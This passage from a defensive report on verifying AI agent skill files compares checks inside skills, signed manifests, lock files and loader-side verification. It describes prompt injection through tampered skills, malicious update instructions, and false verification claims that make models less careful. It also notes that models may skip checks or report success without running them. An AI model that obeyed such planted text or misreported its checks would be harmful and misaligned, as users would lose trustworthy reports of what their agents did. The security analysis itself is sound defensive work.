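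Phan also predicts that the licence check may work best on models that follow instructions with little scrutiny, because a more cautious model could treat the check itself as suspicious and ignore it. The less cautious models would also be more likely to obey an attacker who told them to skip the check. If this is right, training models to resist hidden instructions could make legitimate checks less reliable.

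### How much weight Phan's case study can bear

Phan designed these four protections for one skill and didn't have anyone attack them. The study didn't test models on a tampered copy, so it can't show how often any of the protections would have worked. Phan presents the study as a design analysis and has low to moderate confidence that the principle would hold against anything beyond casual tampering.

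The analysis of what each protection depends on is much stronger than the predictions about models. A person who can edit a text file can delete a sentence from it, and no experiment is needed to show that. But one skill, examined without trials, can't show whether a model would follow the principle or the altered instructions.

Phan bases the predictions partly on an earlier study of about 350 runs with 17 model configurations, in which some conditions had only two runs. Two models that had resisted manipulation in a single run didn't do so consistently when Phan tested them again, which is a good reason not to rely on results from so few runs. Phan wrote the paper with Claude, had ChatGPT and Gemini review it, and notes a possible conflict of interest because Claude's maker produces the software that runs the skill.

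There is better evidence that written warnings fail against a determined attacker. Phan cites a joint study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Prompt-based defences failed against 95% to 99% of attacks. The study didn't test Phan's principle, but it gives little reason to expect a fixed sentence in a skill to do better. Phan calls the principle a stopgap.

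### The circularity argument

Suppose an attacker can replace publish-package on Ana's computer or in the team's repository. The argument against relying on a check inside the skill has four steps:

1. The instruction to check is in the file, so the attacker can delete or change it.
2. The check needs an expected value. If that value is in the same folder, the attacker can replace it too. If it's on a server, the skill gives the server's address, and the attacker can change the address.
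3. The agent reports the result to Ana. The attacker's text can influence that report, so a report of success may come from the attacker.
4. Ana sees the same message whether the file is genuine or the attacker has replaced everything, so the message doesn't tell her which has happened.

Phan rejected a check against an online server because the model would have to trust the skill to name the server that checks whether the skill is trustworthy.

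This argument is purely logical and doesn't show how often attackers replace everything. It also assumes that the attacker knows about the check and can write to every file involved. An attacker who can change SKILL.md but not the manifest may still leave a detectable mismatch.

The check is no longer circular if the attacker can't change either the expected value or the program that compares it. For example, Ana's company could keep a list of approved digests on its own server and have a separate program check each skill, so the skill wouldn't have to contain the check. *The Skill Ceiling* recommends that agent makers do this, and *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a system that checks a skill before its text reaches the agent.

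### Whether the agent carries out the check

Even in an untouched file, a check written as prose runs only if the model carries it out. A model reading a skill may skip the check and go straight to the user's task, whereas a program runs a comparison at the top of its file every time.

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how faithfully agents follow skills. It tested eight models on 177 tasks based on 79 real skills, running each model in both Claude Code and Codex. It scored only requirements that came from the skill itself, leaving out anything a strong model would do without the skill. A version check would count as a requirement from the skill, because a user who asks for a release doesn't ask for the check.

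When agents opened the right skill, the best combinations of model and agent program met 64% of the required steps, on a weighted count, and the worst met 30%. The agent program mattered too, since GPT-5.5 met 63% of the steps in Claude Code and 49% in Codex. Some models opened the right skill for only about a third of the tasks, but that matters less here, because an agent doesn't follow outdated instructions in a skill it never opens.

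These are averages over many kinds of steps, so they don't show how often an agent would skip a version check. Newer models may also do better. But an author can't assume that an agent will carry out a step just because it is in the file.

A skipped check is also easy to miss. If the skill tells the agent to report only problems, Ana sees nothing whether the check succeeds or the agent skips it. The skill's author could ask for a report every time, but then Ana has to read it, and the model could report success without computing anything. In Phan's earlier study, some models visibly went through a security evaluation and reached the wrong conclusion.

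### Six cases

The table shows what each kind of check could find in publish-package if Ana's copy already contains the check and the agent carries it out correctly. These assumptions favour the checks.

| What happened | Version number compared online | Manifest of digests | Text about resisting tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental staleness: Ana still has 1.0 after the team releases 1.1 | Finds it, if the team raised the number | Misses it, because the old files match their old manifest | Misses it |
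| Incomplete copy: the script that scans for passwords is missing | Misses it | Finds it, if the manifest is there | Misses it |
| Local edit: a colleague deletes the scan step | Misses it | Finds it, unless the colleague also updates the digests | Probably misses it |
| Altered file: an attacker changes SKILL.md but not the manifest | Misses it | Finds it, if the agent still does the check | Might help |
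| Altered file and manifest | Misses it | Misses it | Might help, if the attacker leaves the text in place |
| Replayed old version: an attacker supplies 1.0 as if it were current | Finds it, unless the attacker also controls the online number | Misses it, because 1.0 is genuine and complete | Misses it |

These entries follow from how the checks work. The two "might help" entries are the least certain because they depend on the model's judgment, which Phan didn't test.

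A version check detects old copies of a file and a manifest detects incomplete or edited ones, so the two work well together. They still miss tampering by an attacker who changes both the file and the manifest and leaves the version number alone, and any attacker who knows about the manifest has an obvious reason to change it.

An attacker who controls the server that supplies the version number can hide a rollback. If the server lists 1.0 as the latest version, an agent reading the 1.0 file finds no difference. De Valk's version note had none of the protections that package managers use against this attack.

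### Where these checks help

If a script goes missing when a folder is copied from one computer to another, the manifest still lists it. The circularity argument therefore doesn't apply to accidents, and a simple list of digests is enough to find many of them.

Such checks are most useful to people who move skills between products. A chat service may have no permanent folder, git history or startup hook, so the author may have to keep version information in the skill itself. A manifest can at least show whether an upload is complete. snapsynapse advises against skill-provenance for single-file skills that rarely change, or for skills that never leave one git repository, where git tags are enough.

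Authors can make these checks more reliable by giving the model less to do. A script should compute the digests, as in skill-provenance, and the result should distinguish a mismatch from a check that couldn't run. If Ana is offline, the agent should report that it couldn't find out the latest version, not that it has the latest version.

The agent should also do no more than tell the user what the check found. If publish-package is out of date, Ana can update it through her usual marketplace, where any pins and company rules still apply. An agent that downloads new text from an address in the skill and follows it bypasses those protections.

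### Why an update instruction looks like an attack

A legitimate update instruction directs the agent to fetch new text or code from an outside address and use it. A malicious skill can contain much the same instruction, as the Paperclip clones did. AIR's demonstration skill also relied on one.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) found that agents followed harmful text in skill files in up to 80% of cases. Warnings in the system prompt generally reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

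Scanners can't easily distinguish legitimate update instructions from malicious ones by their form. Liu and colleagues searched for several suspicious patterns, including code that fetches and runs a remote script. They confirmed only a small share of the skills flagged across all patterns as malicious, and the flagged behavior in many of the others presumably had an ordinary purpose.

A marketplace that rejected every skill with such a pattern would therefore also reject honest authors' update checks. If it accepted them all, attackers could get their downloads through by describing them as updates. A reviewer has to find out who controls the address and what the agent does with the reply. Reading a version number and showing it to the user is much less risky than running whatever comes back.

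### How a claim of verification can mislead

A skill can also contain a statement that someone has already verified it. Such a statement takes little effort to write, and an attacker can copy it from a legitimate skill along with everything else. The template behind the 85 brand impersonations contained similar assurances.

The best evidence that such claims affect models comes from code review. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models vulnerable and fixed versions of the same functions, with notes attached from an analysis program. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing one was missing (a false alarm).

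The first model tested detected 11 percentage points fewer real vulnerabilities when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. In a second round, four of seven new models detected 13 to 19 points fewer. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models apparently examined warnings more carefully than reassurances.

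A statement of verification in a skill also reassures the model, so it could plausibly make the model less careful about the rest of the text. Nobody has shown this directly. Liu and Gao's models reviewed single C and C++ functions, and the notes came from a separate tool, not from the author of the text under review. The evidence on code is also mixed, since Liu and Gao cite a study of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

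Telling the models to treat the assurances as unproven claims worked on Liu and Gao's first set of code but not on new code. A better method was to have the model check each claim in a separate step and then show it which claims had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and wasn't statistically significant.

The safest approach for a company that uses a model to review skills is probably to remove claims of verification before the model reads the text. A program can separately check the claims that matter, such as a claim that a digest matches the team's release.

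### Whether agents and users get used to these requests

If many legitimate skills include instructions to update themselves, agents may come to treat such instructions as normal. None of the studies in this section tested whether an agent that has seen harmless update instructions is more likely to follow a malicious one.

A model doesn't normally carry lessons from one user's session into the next, but the agent program can save the user's permissions. Phan cites SkillJect, a study of attacks through skills, which warns that users who approve a harmless action and choose not to be asked again may also have approved a closely related harmful one. If Ana permanently allows a command because publish-package uses it to check for updates, another skill may be able to use the same command without asking her.

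People can get used to approval requests too. Phan compares them with cookie notices and cites a study of more than 1.2 million users, in which 68.9% closed or ignored the notice. People may be more careful with skills, because accepting new instructions for an agent is more serious than accepting a cookie. But a developer who has approved 50 harmless updates will probably read the next request less closely than the first.

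De Valk's change puts updates in a hook or an installer, so an ordinary skill has no reason to ask the agent to replace the skill. If most authors did the same, such requests would become unusual, and a user or scanner could reasonably treat one as a warning sign.

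## Verification by the program that loads the file

An attacker who can rewrite the publish-package skill can delete any check written inside it. Having the loader make the check prevents this, because the loader is a separate program. The loader also runs before the model receives the text, so the model can't skip the check or be led by the skill to report a false success.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* tests a research loader of this kind, called SIGIL, which controls whether the model receives a skill it has selected. The researchers altered each of 50 clean skills in five ways, and SIGIL blocked all 250 altered copies. Any digest comparison should detect such changes, so the test mainly shows that the program works as designed. For a typical skill, the check took less than half a millisecond on average, compared with 51 to 157 milliseconds to fetch the skill's record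 from a registry.

The researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't replace the loader. Someone who controls the agent program can simply remove the check.

### Checking one skill, step by step

Suppose the release-tools team publishes version 1.1 of publish-package with this manifest (the digests are invented and shortened):

```
skill: publish-package
release: 2
files:
  SKILL.md: 90d2
  scripts/scan.sh: 4ab7
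```

The release number is a counter that goes up by one each time, so version 1.0 was release 1. The team signs the manifest with its private key and puts the signature in a separate file. When Ana asks her agent to publish a package, the loader does the following:

1. It lists every file in the skill's folder, leaving out the manifest and signature, and refuses the skill if a file is missing or the manifest doesn't list it.
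2. It computes each file's digest and compares it with the manifest.
3. It checks the manifest's signature with the team's public key, which Ana's company stores outside the skill's folder.
4. It compares the release number with the highest one it has accepted for this skill. If that was 3, it refuses release 2.
5. If every check passes, it gives the model the text and saves the release number. Otherwise, it keeps the text from the model and tells Ana which check failed.

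The digests and the signature catch different changes. In *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*, Pico demonstrates this with a skill from AgentLair, which is developing a signing service. After Pico added one byte to the skill's README, the signature was still valid because it covered the recorded digest, not the files. But the new digest didn't match the recorded one, so the program rejected the skill.

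The loader has to give the model the same bytes it checked. If it reads the file again after the check, someone could change the text in between. It also needs a record of which key belongs to which skill, or one trusted author could sign a replacement for another author's skill.

### A formal version

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, defines a skill as three parts:

Skill = (M, content, σ)

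M is the manifest, content is the SKILL.md file with its scripts and documents, and σ is a signature over both. The manifest has five required fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `label` | How sensitive the skill is, which limits who may sign it and who may load it |
| `caps` | The capabilities the skill needs, such as deleting files or making payments |
| `signer` | Which trusted key signed the skill |
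| `version` | A whole number that rises with each release |
| `verification` | How thoroughly someone has checked the skill's behaviour |

If h is the highest version the loader has seen of a skill, it refuses any manifest of that skill with a version below h. The other refusal rules are in a seven-step loading procedure, which stops at the first failure:

1. Read the manifest, and refuse it if a field is missing or unknown.
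2. Look up the signer in the list of trusted keys.
3. Check the signature.
4. Check that this signer may sign skills with this label.
5. Check that the user may load skills with this label.
6. Check that the signer may vouch for the stated level of verification.
7. Register the skill's capabilities with the part of the program that allows or blocks the agent's actions.

The version rule appears only in the definition of the field, not in the seven steps, so a programmer who implemented only the steps would leave the loader open to rollbacks.

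The manifest also has no expiry date, so a server could withhold updates unnoticed. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work together, handles this better by rejecting expired or revoked manifests.

Metere does not treat a valid signature as a reason to trust a skill's behaviour. A skill starts as "unverified", and at that level a person must approve every irreversible action the agent takes while using it. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill, so the agent can use the listed capabilities without asking. A "tested" skill has also passed trials with agents that try to cause damage. The highest level, "formal", requires a machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its listed capabilities.

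Metere calls the formal level aspirational. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a way to reach it, using proofs that the agent program rechecks at startup. In its worked example, the first stage found that the manifest left out one kind of file writing, an omission that an earlier human review had missed.

Metere based the design on enclawed, a working open-source program that includes a loader for signed modules. The published experiments test a different part of the design, which compares the log of approved actions with what actually changed. In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every planted discrepancy and raised no false alarms. The experiments didn't test the loader on altered or outdated skills, so they don't show how reliably it refuses them.

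### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA already publishes signed skills. NVIDIA says it scans each one and adds a card that describes its owner, dependencies and limitations. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains how users can check the signatures. Each signature is in a file called `skill.oms.sig` and covers everything else in the skill's folder. The user downloads NVIDIA's certificate, installs a verification program and runs one command. By default, the check should fail even if someone has only added a file.

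This is a good way to check a download, but the user or an automated build has to run the command. If a colleague later deletes a step from the skill, the change goes undetected until someone runs the command again. NVIDIA also doesn't describe comparing versions, so an old release with its original signature would presumably pass.

NVIDIA's instructions fetch the certificate from the `main` branch of its skills repository on GitHub. Someone who took over that repository could replace both the skills and the certificate. A company can avoid this by confirming the certificate once and keeping its own copy.

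### Lock files and drift detection

A lock file lets a team check for changes without a signature from the author. gskill, a tool for managing skills, compares each installed folder with the digest in its lock file. The package that does this, *integrity* (pkg.go.dev, 2026), ignores differences in line endings, which often change when people copy text between Windows and other systems. If it can't complete a check, it reports an error instead of a pass.

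gskill sorts skills into nine states, including "modified", "outdated", "partially installed" and "source unavailable". This is more useful than a simple pass or fail, because a user should update an outdated skill but investigate a modified one. The documentation covers version 0.1.0, from June 2026, and warns that the latest version of the module no longer includes this package, so gskill may work differently now.

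Apache Magpie also offers a pin and drift detection, but only to projects that adopt it fully through its `/magpie-setup` skill. An adopting project commits the pin to its own repository and keeps a local snapshot of Magpie's skills. People who install Magpie from a marketplace get the same skills without these protections, and Magpie describes that route as suitable for a quick trial.

Magpie handles upgrades through a skill too, so part of the process depends on the agent following instructions. In Claude Code, a hook uses code to detect a new version, but in Gemini CLI, a text file contains instructions for the model to compare the versions itself.

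### JFrog's skills registry

JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing packages, runs registries where companies can keep their own skills. An installation can fail if the signature is bad or if JFrog's scanner has classed the skill as suspicious or malicious. But according to JFrog's *Troubleshoot Skills Registry*, a missing signature produces only a warning. So if someone alters a signed skill and removes its signature, the user may see a warning instead of a failed installation. A company that signs all its skills would be better off refusing unsigned ones.

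The scanner isn't switched on for every repository. Where it is, users can't install a new skill until the scan finishes. Elsewhere, a skill can stay "Not scanned" indefinitely, and users can still install it.

The registry keeps earlier versions, and users can request one by number. This is useful when a new release is broken, but it also means a valid signature doesn't show that a skill is current. All these checks happen when the user installs the skill. JFrog's guide doesn't describe another check when the agent loads it.

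### SkillFortify

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, an open-source tool that scans skills, works out which versions can be installed together, and writes a lock file with a SHA-256 digest for each skill. It also gives each skill a trust score and can produce an inventory of everything an agent has installed.

SkillFortify's main benchmark result is an F1 score of 96.15%. F1 combines how many malicious skills a scanner finds with how often its warnings are right. On the benchmark's 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify found 250 of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms.

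This result measures detection of malware, not tampering. A program generated all 540 skills, and each malicious one contained a known type of attack. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real harmless skills, which often run commands and use the network, would be a harder test. The scanner did worst on the attacks most similar to substitution. It caught four of the eight skills with names resembling a legitimate skill's, and none of the eight that used the name of a company's private skill. It can't reliably recognize either kind from the files alone because it needs a list of the genuine names.

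Bhardwaj generated lock files for ten sets of skills twice and got identical files each time. This shows that the tool is consistent, but not that it catches altered skills. The design calls for an installer to compare each skill with its recorded digest, but Bhardwaj doesn't describe any of the tool's five commands as doing this. The lock file also contains a digest of its own entries, but anyone who can edit the file can recompute that digest.

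SkillFortify leaves signing, a protocol for verifying skills in registries, and limits on what a skill can do while running to future work. It can therefore help a team decide what to install, but it doesn't yet control what an agent loads.

### What the major agents check by default

OpenAI's Codex has no built-in signature check for SKILL.md files, according to *Agent Skill Security* (2026), an independent guide from July. Administrators can limit which sources Codex accepts, but skills from those sources don't need to be signed. *SkillGate and the Skill Supply-Chain Gap* (2026) notes that `npx skills add`, a command that installs skills for coding agents, doesn't verify signatures either.

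There is less direct evidence about whether Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI verify skill signatures. The skill format has no signature field, so each product would need its own method. Claude Code checks the digests of some downloads, but a digest doesn't show who wrote a file. Plugin4Shell revealed that several agents didn't check even pinned commits, so probably none of these four products verifies skill signatures by default.

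Users can get some protection by choosing a stricter installer. *gh skill* (2026) describes a GitHub command that can pin a skill to one exact commit when installing it for Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and other agents. The user has to request the pin, and it doesn't prevent later edits to the installed copy.

### The six cases again

The table below shows how the loader's checks would handle the six cases from the previous section, assuming that the loader runs the check every time it loads publish-package and that an attacker can't change the loader, the lock file, the trusted key or the saved release number.

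| What happened | Digest in a lock file | Signature on the whole folder | Signature and highest release seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental staleness: Ana still has 1.0 after the team releases 1.1 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the loader has already seen 1.1 |
| Incomplete copy: the scan script is missing | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Local edit: a colleague deletes the scan step | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
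| Altered file: an attacker changes SKILL.md | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Altered file and manifest | Finds it, because the lock file is separate | Finds it, because the attacker doesn't have the key | Finds it, for the same reason |
| Replayed old version: an attacker supplies 1.0 after Ana has used 1.1 | Finds it, if the lock file has the digest of 1.1 | Misses it, because the team really did sign 1.0 | Finds it |

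The biggest improvement over checks inside the skill is in the fifth row, a case the unsigned manifest missed. The results in the lock file column depend on where the team keeps that file. If the lock file is in the same repository as the skill, someone who can edit both without review can still hide the change.

None of the three methods reliably finds accidental staleness. For that, the loader still needs something like a TUF listing with an expiry date.

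A rule against old versions can also make it harder for a team to undo a bad release. Atlan's documentation for its Claude Code plugin describes a reasonable solution, in which the plugin's runtime blocks automatic downgrades but a separate command allows a deliberate rollback. Under Metere's rule, the team could instead republish the old text with a higher version number.

### Signed skills can still be harmful

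Signing a malicious skill is as easy as signing a useful one, as NVIDIA, Pico and Metere all acknowledge. The attackers in the ClawHavoc campaign published their own skills, so they could have signed them.

A signature or digest can make a review more useful by tying its result to particular files. In SIGIL, six scanning methods together decide whether a skill is acceptable, and the loader then makes sure that the agent gets the approved version. In a test on 1,079 skills, the six methods together missed 1.5% of the malicious ones. The loader can't correct a mistake in the review, so it would deliver the missed skills intact. The true miss rate may be higher, because the researchers used similar scanners to help label the skills.

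A company should require both a valid signature and a review. People may read "signature valid" as "safe", so it would be better for the loader to display something like "unchanged since our security team reviewed it on 4 March".

### Stolen keys

Someone who steals the team's key can sign a malicious version 1.2, and every check in the table except a lock file that still records 1.1 will accept it. Pico's design includes an address where programs can check whether a publisher has withdrawn a signature, but someone has to discover the theft first. Metere's threat model excludes theft of the operator's own key.

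Signing still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs the key as well as access to the repository, the marketplace or Ana's disk. This benefit mostly disappears if the team keeps the key in the same account as the repository, because one stolen password then gives access to both. TUF uses separate keys for separate jobs, which can limit the damage from a single theft.

A team also has to decide what happens to sessions already running when it withdraws a key. Metere thinks the agent program should remove the affected skills before its next controlled action, but lists this as an open problem. Ending the session may be simpler, because the skill's text is already in the conversation.

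### Authors who won't sign

Many skills are a few pages of instructions that someone wrote in an afternoon. Li and colleagues note that skill authors publish without the lock files and automatic checks that keep known vulnerabilities out of more mature software. Most of them seem unlikely to start managing signing keys. Sigstore would make this easier by letting them sign with an existing account, but they would still have to make the effort to sign.

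A company can verify a skill without its author's help, though. In Metere's design, anyone the operator trusts can sign it. Ana's security team could review a stranger's skill, sign it with the company's key and have the loader accept only skills signed with that key. A lock file is even simpler, because the team only has to record the digest of the files it reviewed.

The objection is stronger for people who use agents on their own. They have no security team, and a loader that rejected unsigned skills would block nearly everything they might want to install. A warning is more realistic for them, together with a saved digest so that the loader can show the warning again if the text changes.

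### Useful edits that a strict check blocks

If Ana corrects a spelling mistake in publish-package, a strict loader will refuse to load it. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) points out that digests can't distinguish a tidied file from a rewritten or malicious one. It proposes a fingerprint that stays similar when a skill changes slightly, so a program can find the reviewed version that the edited skill came from and show the differences. This could be useful for forks, but the researchers haven't yet validated part of the scoring on new skills. A similar fingerprint also doesn't mean an edit is safe, since deleting the password scan changes only one line.

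NVIDIA tells users to verify a skill again after editing it. If they have changed a signed file, the check will fail, and they can't make a new NVIDIA signature without NVIDIA's key, so they need another way to approve their own version. The loader could ask them about the edit as it would about an update, and record the new digest as a local edit. Metere similarly requires that after someone approves a change to a skill, the skill be verified again before the next session.

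The rules should also depend on the file. A team may edit AGENTS.md several times a day, and its members already review the changes in git. If the program refused to load the file after each edit, people would soon turn the check off. For such files, it's probably enough to record which text the agent received.

### Recording which text an agent loaded

Suppose a password turns up in a package that Ana's agent published on 12 March. Her team added a password scan to the plugin's instructions on 9 March and wants to know whether her agent had that instruction. The version number can't show this, because the team labelled the plugin 1.0.0 both before and after the change. Her current files can't show it either, since she may have updated the plugin after the incident.

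The loader could answer the question by recording the digest, source and load time of each file in every session. Here is an invented example:

```
{
  "session": "ana-2026-03-12-02",
  "agent": "example-agent 4.2",
  "model": "example-model",
  "files": [
    {
      "file": "AGENTS.md",
      "source": "our-team/website, commit 31bd",
      "digest": "sha256:77c0",
      "check": "not signed",
      "loaded_at": "2026-03-12T09:02:51Z"
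    },
    {
      "file": "publish-package/SKILL.md",
      "source": "our-team/release-tools, commit a1f3",
      "digest": "sha256:5e1b",
      "check": "signature valid",
      "loaded_at": "2026-03-12T09:14:07Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The digest 5e1b belongs to the 2 March version, which had no scan. The team now knows that Ana's agent was following old instructions, and it can search for other sessions with the same digest. The team also has to keep a copy of each version to read the text later, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its digest. This takes little space, since one copy serves every session that loaded that version.

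The record has to come from the text the loader gives the model. According to Anthropic, hooks in Claude Code can run a script or send details of an event to a server, so a team could use one to record the files on disk. But in the fault MadAppGang reported, the loader apparently used a different copy from the one the settings showed, so a script that followed the settings would have recorded the digest of the wrong copy.

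The loader should add an entry to the record at the start of a session and again whenever it reloads a plugin, opens a reference document or shortens a skill to save space. If the agent takes directions from a web page or an MCP server, the record should also include a digest of that text.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, because a malicious skill could tell it to remove the evidence. The loader can send each entry to a separate server immediately after writing it. In Metere's design, each log entry also includes a digest of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An attacker who controls the whole log could rebuild the chain, so the team should regularly save the latest digest somewhere else.

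Even a complete record shows only which instructions the agent received. If the digest had been 90d2, Ana's agent would have received the instruction to scan for passwords but might have skipped the scan. The team would have to check the session's command history to see whether `scan.sh` ran before the package went out.
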